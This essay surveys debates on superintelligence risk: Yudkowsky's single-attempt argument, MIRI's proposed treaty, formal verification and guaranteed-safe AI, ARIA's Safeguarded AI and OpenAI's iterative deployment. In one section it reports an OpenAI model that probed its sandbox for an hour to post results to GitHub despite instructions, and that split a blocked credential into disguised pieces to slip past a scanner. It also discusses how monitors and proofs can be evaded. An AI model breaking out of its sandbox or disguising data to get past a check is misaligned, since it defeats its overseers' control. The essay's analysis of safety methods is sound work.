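France could have lost several battles against Germany in 1940 and still won the war, but Yudkowsky says it would be a mistake to conclude that France had many attempts at the war. This mistake is called the fallacy of composition, which means assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. A new shoe company can redesign a bad shoe several times, but it usually can't start again once its investors' money has run out. Similarly, developers may correct thousands of errors in an AI system and still be unable to correct the one that lets it take over.

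Yudkowsky argues that a gradual process can still leave too little time to respond, in reply to some critics who take "one attempt" to mean that AI will become superintelligent almost overnight. Mars Observer took eleven months to reach Mars. The German army crossed the border one battalion after another, but France needed enough time between the first and the last to understand what was happening and rebuild its defences. A slow rise in AI's abilities would give people more time to study failures, but there would still be a first AI that could kill everyone.

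He also rejects the claim, which others attribute to him, that people can learn nothing from weaker AI. He says that Mars Observer would have failed much sooner if NASA had learned nothing from earlier probes. Testing can help a great deal and still leave only one attempt. For example, suppose a spacecraft has twenty faults, each of which would destroy it after launch, and engineers have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given one beforehand. On average they will find nineteen. If the chances are independent, the probability that they find all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With better tests that find each fault 99 per cent of the time, it rises to about 82 per cent.

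Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to people who propose building several superintelligences to police one another. He thinks the scheme would fail for other reasons, but he argues that even if it is a good idea, people would not get to try a different scheme if it went wrong.

In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, readers argued over whether AI safety researchers such as Paul Christiano, Sam Marks and Joe Carlsmith had misunderstood Yudkowsky. One reader thought that these researchers accept there will be a first critical try but disagree with him about how much people can learn before it. If so, agreeing that there is only "one attempt" would not settle the disagreement.

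### Why they conclude that nobody should try

A single attempt can succeed, as Sweden's did when it switched its traffic to the right. So Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that nobody should build superintelligence now also depends on the premise that people understand AI far too poorly for a first attempt to work.

Yudkowsky compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had many working recipes but did not know why they worked and could not predict which new ones would. He also imagines someone asking an aerospace engineer to build a contagious virus that stops people ageing. The engineer would refuse, because the careful procedures that sometimes get a probe to Mars begin with a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and nobody has such a design for the virus. He thinks nobody has one for superintelligence either, and that "nobody that wise would try to brew up a machine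 superintelligence" with anything like present methods. The essay supports this mostly with comparisons. A reader who thinks developers understand their systems much better than alchemists understood metals could accept all four premises about the single attempt and still reject the conclusion.

Yudkowsky says he has never wanted researchers to work out alignment from pure theory before they build anything, though critics often attribute this view to him. He has written that he would accept a powerful AI that could do something of decisive importance, provided it had less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects present methods to fall short of even that standard.

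He and Soares still want much more theory than anyone has now. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that engineers sometimes succeed at the first attempt when they have robust tools and theories that predict well, and that the field of AI clearly lacks these. They also want experiments, but they think people need to understand what happened in an experiment before they can rely on its results in new conditions.

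### MIRI's mathematical research

MIRI's history helps explain why people believe it wanted to rely on pure theory. For much of the 2010s, its researchers worked on mathematical problems about idealised reasoners. They asked how such a reasoner could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and how to design one that would not resist correction. They also studied how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it had not yet had time to prove, and in 2016 they published a theory of this called "Logical Induction".

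MIRI said the work was meant to make people less confused about what they were trying to build. Yudkowsky explained this in a 2018 dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", about people who want to reach the Moon but don't have Newton's physics. They try to work out how a cannonball could circle an idealized Earth without falling. The answer would not give them a rocket or guarantee a safe landing, but they would not know where to point a rocket without it.

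MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) warned against expecting too much from proofs, and used an encryption method from 1979 as an example. Its inventor, Michael Rabin, proved that decrypting messages without the key was as hard as factoring a very large number, which mathematicians believed would take impractically long. The proof was correct, but it did not protect against an attacker who tricks the key's owner into decrypting a few specially chosen messages and uses the results to find the factors.

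Some critics thought MIRI was trying to prove an AI safe, which Yudkowsky says mathematics cannot do even in principle. Others doubted that the research would help much with real AI systems. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 but said it had strong reservations about the research. A commenter in the forum discussion *Many mathematical methods of AI safety are useless* was "pretty sure" that MIRI had historically thought piecemeal engineering very unlikely to make a cobbled-together AI safe. The commenter sympathized with this view and compared AI safety to computer security, where patches help a little but are no substitute for designing a system to be secure from the start.

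If that commenter is right, the critics were partly right too. MIRI wanted developers to understand a design before relying on it and had little faith in fixing one patch by patch, though it did not expect a proof of safety. Companies later built large language models by training them, without that kind of understanding. By 2024 MIRI had made it a priority to persuade the public and governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

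### The proposed ban

Yudkowsky and Soares published a draft treaty with their book, and in November 2025 MIRI's governance team published a fuller proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement would stop the development of superintelligence until "AI development can proceed without these risks". People could continue to use current AI systems that are safe.

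According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would make the agreement first, and other countries would join later. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and developers would have to report runs of more than 10²² and let inspectors monitor them. The limit is less than a tenth of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-4, the first of about 30 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025.

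Chips are easier to find than software, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so countries would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a monitored site. This limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version published with the book, gives the speed of one H100 as 990 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them running at full speed would need 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) seconds, or about two years, to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. Someone could hide a cluster of that size, but would have to wait a long time for the result. The draft describes its numbers as guesses that need further study.

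As algorithms improve, developers will need less computing to train a dangerous AI. MIRI therefore wants an international body to adjust the limits on computing, and it wants to restrict research into better AI chips and much more efficient ways of training general AI. Research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Inspectors may find the research rules harder to enforce, because research is easier to hide than a large cluster of chips, which needs a building and a lot of electricity. If sanctions and other measures failed, countries could launch cyber or military attacks on sites where someone was developing superintelligence. A country that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give a year's notice.

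MIRI expects governments to reach such an agreement gradually. They might begin with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then exchange information about their most powerful systems, and only later negotiate limits on training. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises, in the notes to its draft treaty, against choosing smaller measures that let AI research continue for now. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. The ban would delay any good a superintelligence might do.

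The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, asks for less. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

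The statement sets no limit on computing and does not specify what evidence should convince scientists. People who expect that evidence to come from experiments on weaker AI could sign it, and so could people who think only a deep theory would do. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes signatories who describe the demand quite differently. Bengio wanted scientists to find out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a very high standard. Stuart Russell, another AI scientist, said the proposal was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The signatories could agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it, like the liberals and conservatives in Lindblom's example of old-age insurance.

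Lifting the prohibition would also require public support. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe but most people did not want one, the prohibition would remain in force.

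## Proving a design safe before using it

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, 2024) proposes that before anyone uses a powerful AI system, its developers should have to produce a quantitative guarantee that it will not cause certain harms. The guarantee might be a proof that a harm will never happen, or a proven upper limit on its probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that testing could give enough confidence. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they also worried that a deceptive AI might behave well only during testing. They compared AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and deeper engineering theory has since helped bring the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Theory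 clearly helped a great deal, but engineers worked out some of it by studying collapsed bridges.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made a bolder proposal in *Provably safe systems*. It relies on the fact that a mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. The proof checker for Metamath, a system for computer-checked mathematics, is only 300 lines long. People can use a proof written by an AI they do not trust, because the checker will reject it if the AI has made a mistake or tried to cheat.

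Tegmark and Omohundro would begin by training a neural network to do a task, since networks learn much better than other programs. People would then write a specification, with AI helping them notice anything they had left out. Next, an AI would turn what the network had learned into ordinary code and prove that the code met the specification. Computer scientists call a program with such a proof "proof-carrying code", an idea from the 1990s. Finally, powerful chips everywhere would check the proof and run only code with a valid one.

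In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example of the hardest step. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a short program to do the same. Researchers then proved that the program would add any numbers correctly, including ones not in the network's training data. Large language models have learned far more than addition, and Tegmark and Omohundro accepted that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They also accepted that some researchers think this would be too late. They hoped that a separate AI could analyze the network from outside instead.

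"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI", a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, starts its argument from a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, which says that any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro reasoned that if no proof exists that a computer is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently powerful hostile AI may well find it.

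This argument is weaker than it sounds. The proof that a system is safe may be too long for anyone to find or even write down. A chip with a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The theorem also applies to a computer as the axioms describe it, and the real computer may differ. Tegmark and Omohundro argued against settling for good evidence, because a hostile AI could manipulate evidence but could not prove something false. However, such an AI might be able to tamper with the sensors that a proven system uses to detect what is happening around it. They listed sensors with provably correct readings among the unsolved problems.

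### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general scheme with three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings and how its actions affect them. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is a program that determines whether the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, and produces a proof or a bound that others can check.

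In its simplest form, the claim that the verifier has to establish is:

*In every environment that the world model allows, the probability of a listed harm within a stated time is at most ε.*

Here ε is a small number that people choose in advance, such as one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues thought society should choose it collectively.

The phrase "every environment" accounts for Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. If engineers have good records of, say, how often a valve fails, the model can include a probability. If they don't, the model can include a range without assigning probabilities to the values in it, and the proof must then hold for all of them.

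Each part can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues ranked verifiers from 0 to 10, with improvised tests at level 1 and a proof short enough for a person to read at level 10. They counted only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. At the top of their scale for specifications is one that covers everything people might want in every context, but they did not require anyone to write it. A specification for a self-driving car could cover collisions and traffic law and leave out the rest of human values, though the guarantee would then cover only the harms listed in the specification.

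Listing harms can be difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one, but somebody still has to choose the default. If a company's AI sets wages, for example, whether a pay freeze harms the staff depends on whether they could normally expect a rise. A measure that usually correlates with harm may be easier to write down, but a capable system can find ways to score well on it while still doing harm.

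### A proof about a water tank

Suppose a controller fills a town's water tank, which overflows when the water is 100 centimetres deep. Once a minute, the controller reads a sensor. If the reading is below 90, it opens the inlet valve for the next minute, and otherwise it closes the valve. The only harm in the specification is an overflow. The world model makes these assumptions:

- The water starts less than 97 centimetres deep.
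- With the valve open, between 4 and 5 centimetres of water flow in each minute. With it closed, none does.
- The town uses between 0 and 3 centimetres a minute.
- The sensor is never wrong by more than 2 centimetres.
- Each time the controller sets the valve, the chance that the valve sticks open is at most one in a billion.

If a minute begins with the water below 97 centimetres and the valve works, the next minute will also begin with the water below 97. When the valve is open, the reading was below 90, so the true depth was below 92 and will still be below 97 a minute later. When the valve is closed, the water cannot rise. The tank therefore never overflows while the valve works. The controller sets the valve 525,600 times a year, so the chance that it sticks at least once is no more than 525,600 in a billion. Engineers can therefore guarantee an ε of about 0.05 per cent for a year.

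The proof covers every pattern of demand that the model allows, including ones that would never come up in years of testing, so engineers do not have to predict when people will take baths.

But suppose the sensor sticks at 60. The controller will hold the valve open, and the tank may overflow within eight minutes. The proof is still valid, but it relies on the assumption that sensors don't stick. Engineers could install three sensors and have the controller use the middle reading. If one sensor sticks, the middle reading will still be within 2 centimetres of the true level, so the same proof works, but it does not work if ice jams all three.

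Dalrymple and colleagues also wanted developers to monitor a system in use for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. Monitoring provides feedback on the model, but like other feedback it can come too late. In the tank, water must rise by at least 1 centimetre a minute while the valve is open, so a reading that has not changed after five minutes contradicts the model, even allowing for errors in the readings. A monitor could then close the valve. If the sensor sticks at 60, the water will be no more than 87 centimetres deep by then, but if it sticks at 85, the tank may overflow in under three minutes, before the monitor has detected anything.

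The specification also has gaps. A controller that never opened the valve would meet it but leave the town without water. Engineers would probably foresee this and require a minimum depth, but they might not foresee a controller that opens and closes the valve so often that pressure surges crack a pipe. A better proof would not reveal this problem, because the specification includes nothing about pipes.

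Even rare errors in the model can greatly weaken a guarantee over time. Dalrymple and colleagues gave a simple rule for a model whose chance of being wrong is at most δ in each step. A design proved to meet its specification for *n* steps in that model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If the model of the tank has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute, the guarantee is about 99.9 per cent for one day but only about 59 per cent for a year. The real chance of avoiding an overflow may be much higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to one, but engineers could not guarantee more than about 59 per cent for the year.

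Partly for this reason, developers might prefer to approve a system for a short period and verify it again at the end. Renewing the approval every day can improve the yearly figure if engineers use what happened each day to correct the model, but renewal alone does not.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Water tanks are simple, and critics doubted that the method would work for the dangers people fear from AI. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that people can prove things about systems of symbols but not about the physical world. When NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they had no proof that the parachute would open or that a transistor would not break. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis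 Dickson cited attributed only about a fifth of the risk to software.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He maintains a widely used software-testing tool and likes formal verification, but thought its supporters in AI safety were claiming too much. If developers prove a system safe relative to a world model, he said, they still have to convince others that the model matches the world, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

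Nora Ammann, who had worked on the 2024 proposal, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agreed that no model matches the world perfectly, but said that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is true whether the temperature reaches 20 or 45. This also answers Dickson's objection that nobody can measure the starting state of the world in enough detail. The proof about the tank requires only that the starting depth is below 97 centimetres.

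Wider ranges are more likely to be true but make it harder to prove anything useful. If the model of the tank allowed the sensor to be wrong by any amount, engineers could not prove any controller safe unless it kept the valve closed. Much of the dispute is about whether the systems people care about have ranges wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Power grids probably do, since engineers already understand them well. Ammann thought the method did not suit problems that depend on what individual people do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally.

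Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's knowledge might exist only inside a neural network, in a form people cannot check. A guarantee also has to cover every plan an attacker could try, even though the attacker needs only one to work.

The two sides came closest to a concrete test when they argued about machines that make DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues imagined an AI that could verify that the risk of a DNA sequence having harmful uses was below a set limit. Dickson thought this would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving that DNA was safe would take something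 like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann replied that a verifier could check each of the virus's proteins against the proteins on the surface of human cells, and approve the sequence only if none of the virus's proteins could help it get in. Nobody would need to predict how ill the virus would make someone. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. And because it tests only whether a virus can enter cells by itself, it would not rule out a danger Dickson had mentioned, that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells with gene-editing tools.

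Omohundro replied to Ammann's comment with a more modest proposal. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and engineers would prove only that the machine could not make anything else. This seems much more achievable, and it would stop an AI from using the machine to make a new virus. But the proof would not show that the approved sequences were safe, so the board would have to judge that by other means. The 2023 paper went further and described AI that would not produce biochemical designs "unless they were provably safe for humans".

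### What "guaranteed" means

Dickson accused the programme's supporters of promising failure rates of zero. Ammann said Dickson was presenting a false choice between certainty and mere estimates. A proof might show that two pumps will never run at the same time, or that the chance of a pipe overheating is at most 1 per cent. A weaker proof might show only that a calculation will approach a correct limit if it runs for long enough. People would have more reason to trust the answer the longer the calculation ran, but they could not be sure of it at any given moment.

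She also answered the complaint that guarantees over short periods would be useless. A powerful AI could run a system while a verifier checked only that a simple backup controller could still take over safely. In the water tank example, the AI could open the valve for reasons nobody understood, as long as closing it a minute later would still prevent an overflow. The verifier would repeat this check every minute, without having to predict what the AI would do next year.

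Hatfield-Dodds had objected that a large AI model contains billions of numbers and that nobody can prove much about it. Ammann largely agreed, but said she did not want to prove things about the model itself. Nobody would need to understand how the AI worked, provided that a verifier checked everything it produced before anyone used it.

An AI might still hide a message or a trap in an answer that passed the check. Ammann suggested giving it only problems with a single correct answer and having it prove that there is no other. The AI could then influence people only by choosing whether to give that answer or refuse. A commenter asked how much economically valuable work this rule would allow. Many useful tasks, such as designing a bridge or writing a letter, have many acceptable answers. Ammann would also accept a looser rule that limits how many answers the AI can choose from.

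In a short reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware", a word for products that companies announce but never deliver. He complained that its supporters talked about well-understood systems to show it was feasible, but about near-future AI in general to show it was important. He also said that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. He is wrong about monitoring, as the stuck sensor in the water tank shows, because the monitor checks the assumptions on which the guarantee depends. But an ordinary reader would take "guaranteed safe" to mean more than "safe if the assumptions hold".

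His complaint about scope is harder to answer. Ammann presented the method as a way to contain AI that could copy itself onto other computers or manipulate people, but not AI clever enough to discover and exploit new laws of physics. So even if the method works, it would not satisfy those who think people will get only one attempt at superintelligence.

She argued more convincingly that the method forces people to write down their assumptions. Every plan for safe AI relies on some assumptions about the world. An assumption in a published model may still be false, but a regulator can challenge it more easily than one a company has never stated.

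### The record of verified software

The best-known example of formal verification on real software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that the code meets its specification. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and left out the assembly code and the startup code. It was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every line of code it covered, and the whole project took about 25 person-years.

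The proof took about 20 of those years, nearly half of which went into tools that others could reuse. The developers thought they could verify a similar kernel in about six. Student projects and work on adapting the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects before the developers began checking the C code against its specification in earnest. The proof turned up another 144, many of them simple slips that could have crashed the kernel or let in an attacker. But each later change to the code meant changing the proof as well. One new feature affected less than 5 per cent of the code, yet verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. Having to redo months of proof after each improvement makes it harder for a team to proceed in small steps.

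The developers acknowledged that a cynic could say they had only proved that the code had the same bugs as the specification. But the specification was shorter and simpler than the code, so it was easier to check. Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document from May 2026, that the American defence research agency DARPA put seL4 and other verified components into real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and that the components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

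Compilers, which translate code into instructions a computer can run, allow a fairer comparison because many are unverified. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool that generated random programs and used it to test compilers for three years. They reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

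Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved most of it correct. They wrote that "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent" from it. The middle end, which rearranges a program to make it faster, was one of the parts CompCert's developers had verified. The mistranslations that the testing did find came from parts the proof did not cover. In one case, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for the space the processor allows. The model of the processor used in the proof did not include that limit.

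In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in software that runs across several computers at once. They examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, in the code connecting the verified part to the rest of the computer, and in supporting tools. The proofs covered the protocols, which are the rules the computers use to coordinate. Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in these protocols after more than eight months of looking.

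These results are good evidence that proofs work for what they cover. They also support Hatfield-Dodds's argument, because most of the remaining errors involved the proofs' assumptions. In all these projects, those assumptions were about computers, which people design to behave predictably. A verified AI that ran a hospital or a factory would depend on many more assumptions, about things that nobody designed.

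### How AI has made proofs cheaper

Twenty-five person-years is a lot of work for a few thousand lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to reduce that work, and it has done so quickly. In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI could now prove that existing code met its specification in 96 per cent of test cases, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. It did worse when it also had to write the code, succeeding in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny (a programming language designed for verification), 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. In *Prediction*, published in December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann noted that formal verification had been a fringe pursuit for decades and predicted that AI would make it common in ordinary software engineering.

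AI had been improving at mathematical proofs for several years. Tegmark and Omohundro noted that an OpenAI system proved 56.5 per cent of Metamath's theorems automatically in 2020, and that a group at Meta reached 82.6 per cent in 2022. Later language models learned partly from the feedback of proof assistants, which are programs that check whether a proof is correct. Ammann wrote in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that success rates on miniF2F, a standard set of mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent within a year.

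Mathematicians usually agree on the statement they want to prove, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Software has no such agreed statement. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of names, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, which should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input. A human colleague would have known this without being told, but an AI searching for any program with a valid proof might not consider it.

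A specification for an AI that manages a power grid would have to cover thousands of such details. Some involve disputes over values, such as whose electricity to cut first in a shortage. Easier proofs do not settle these disputes, and they let people produce verified systems faster than anyone can read the specifications. Ammann writes that as proofs become easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then need to examine with great care.

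AI can also help with specifications by looking for strange cases that a specification allows, such as the empty list, or by showing people a situation in which two versions give different answers. But people can use a proof from an AI they don't trust only because a simple program can check it, and no such program can check whether a specification matches what people want. If an AI left something out of a specification, on purpose or by accident, somebody would have to notice. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to keep specifications under human control for this reason.

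Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but predicted that it would not help much with modelling the physical world until superintelligence arrived. AI's success at proving theorems does not test this prediction, because those proofs did not require modelling anything physical.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and transport under mathematical guarantees of safety. Its political aim was to use that success to help persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the safety proof before letting the AI's decisions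 take effect.

ARIA divided the work into three parts. Some teams would build the mathematical languages and tools, others would train specialised AI to use them, and the rest would apply the results to real problems. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the AI training part, for which it had set aside £18 million.

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. He now thought general-purpose models would soon be able to do most of what the specialised AI was meant to do. He told two colleagues he would probably not choose any of the applicants, and one of them asked why they did not just stop. Dalrymple quickly agreed, as did ARIA's chief executive, and the money went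 into the tools instead.

Dalrymple also came to think the programme had to be useful sooner, though he still believed in the original vision. He now expected AI to transform society earlier than he had previously thought, so he wanted results in areas where people find out quickly whether something works. He pointed to a danger that does not depend on superintelligence. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires and now often send them over the internet, while AI is enabling more people to carry out sophisticated attacks. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect these connections.

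In May 2026 Ammann, by then the programme's director, gave up part of its political aim in a document she wrote that month. She judged that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely to come in time. The programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with secure software and hardware. This is closer to what Wildavsky recommended, although a verified firewall still protects only against the kinds of attack its designers describe in advance.

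So a programme to guarantee safety in advance had to change course in response to feedback. Dalrymple's forecast was wrong, the error showed up before ARIA had committed the money, and the people in charge were willing to act on it. A research agency can do this easily, because cancelling a round of grants disappoints some applicants and harms hardly anyone else, so the case is little evidence that people could correct a mistake with a dangerous AI in the same way. It also doesn't show that the gatekeeper was a bad idea. ARIA changed course because AI improved faster than Dalrymple had planned for and governments seemed unlikely to agree in time, not because it had tested a gatekeeper and found that it failed.

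The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, also depends more on the behaviour of general-purpose AI than its first plan did. Ammann assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without people having to trust them blindly, because a checker will examine their proofs. But she writes that how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She also leaves open whether to assume that the leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

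## The case for learning from AI systems as they are built

The companies that build the leading AI models mostly expect to learn how steerable the models are by building and using them. OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*: releasing successive AI systems and using what happens with each to make the next ones safer. One plan at Anthropic is to test models for misalignment and retrain any that are found to be misaligned. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely less on the companies, because they expect AI to spread slowly enough for the rest of society to adjust.

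### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out the argument in "Planning for AGI and Beyond" in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. He thought a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because people and governments would have time to see what AI could do, adapt the economy and write rules for it. OpenAI would also gain experience with weaker systems before running powerful ones. Altman added that the company would change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of releasing models shifted.

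By 2025 the company was basing its case on a claim about how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. If that were right, developers could learn little about AGI from existing systems, and the most they could do was practise by treating weak systems more cautiously than they required. OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, developers could learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the present one, which they could not do if they held it back.

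OpenAI called these lessons "useful but not definitive" for later systems. It said it might give a riskier model only to trusted users, or release the model's outputs instead of the model itself.

OpenAI gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as an example of its older approach because it had at first withheld the model for fear of misuse. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and looked for signs of misuse as it did so, which is a good example of iterative deployment. Brundage also thought the new statement leaned towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Two companies can both say they are proceeding gradually and still act differently when evidence is scarce, as it usually is with a new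 kind of model. A company that wants evidence of safety before each step will wait, while one that stops only on evidence of danger will go ahead.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. He also applied the idea more broadly, writing that society has to contend with each new level of AI ability and work out how to live with it, and that no AI company can ensure a good future alone. If AI makes it easier to create a new disease, for example, people will need defences that work against any pathogen.

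### A model that got out of its sandbox

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives OpenAI's most detailed example of learning from use. It describes an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. When staff began using the model, they saw behaviour that the company's tests had missed.

In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. But participants in the public benchmark it was working on were supposed to submit results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one, and made the submission. In another task, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, so it split the credential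 into two disguised pieces that its program rejoined when it ran.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them. It also built a monitor that examines the whole task, because a series of actions can be unacceptable even if each one looks fine. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

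This is close to what supporters of gradual progress promise. The errors appeared early, did little damage and led to changes that the company had not thought to make beforehand. But the lessons came from limited use inside the company, so they don't show that OpenAI had to release the model to the public to learn. One effect was also irreversible. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. That was harmless because the submission contained a way to train small models faster, but it would have mattered more if the model had posted instructions for making a weapon.

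The new safeguards did not cover everything. In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The earlier model took about an hour to get out of its sandbox, and a stronger one might be faster.

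OpenAI's leaders have since become more worried about speed. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), still wanted developers to build up the evidence for each more capable system step by step. But he also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would move as confidence in safety grew, but they did not explain who would enforce it, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026).

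### Planning for a problem of unknown difficulty

Anthropic starts from the view that nobody knows how hard alignment is. "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) describes three cases. In the optimistic case, existing methods are mostly enough, and people should worry more about misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a great deal of scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, people cannot control an AI much more capable than themselves, and a company can help most by collecting evidence of this and persuading everyone to stop.

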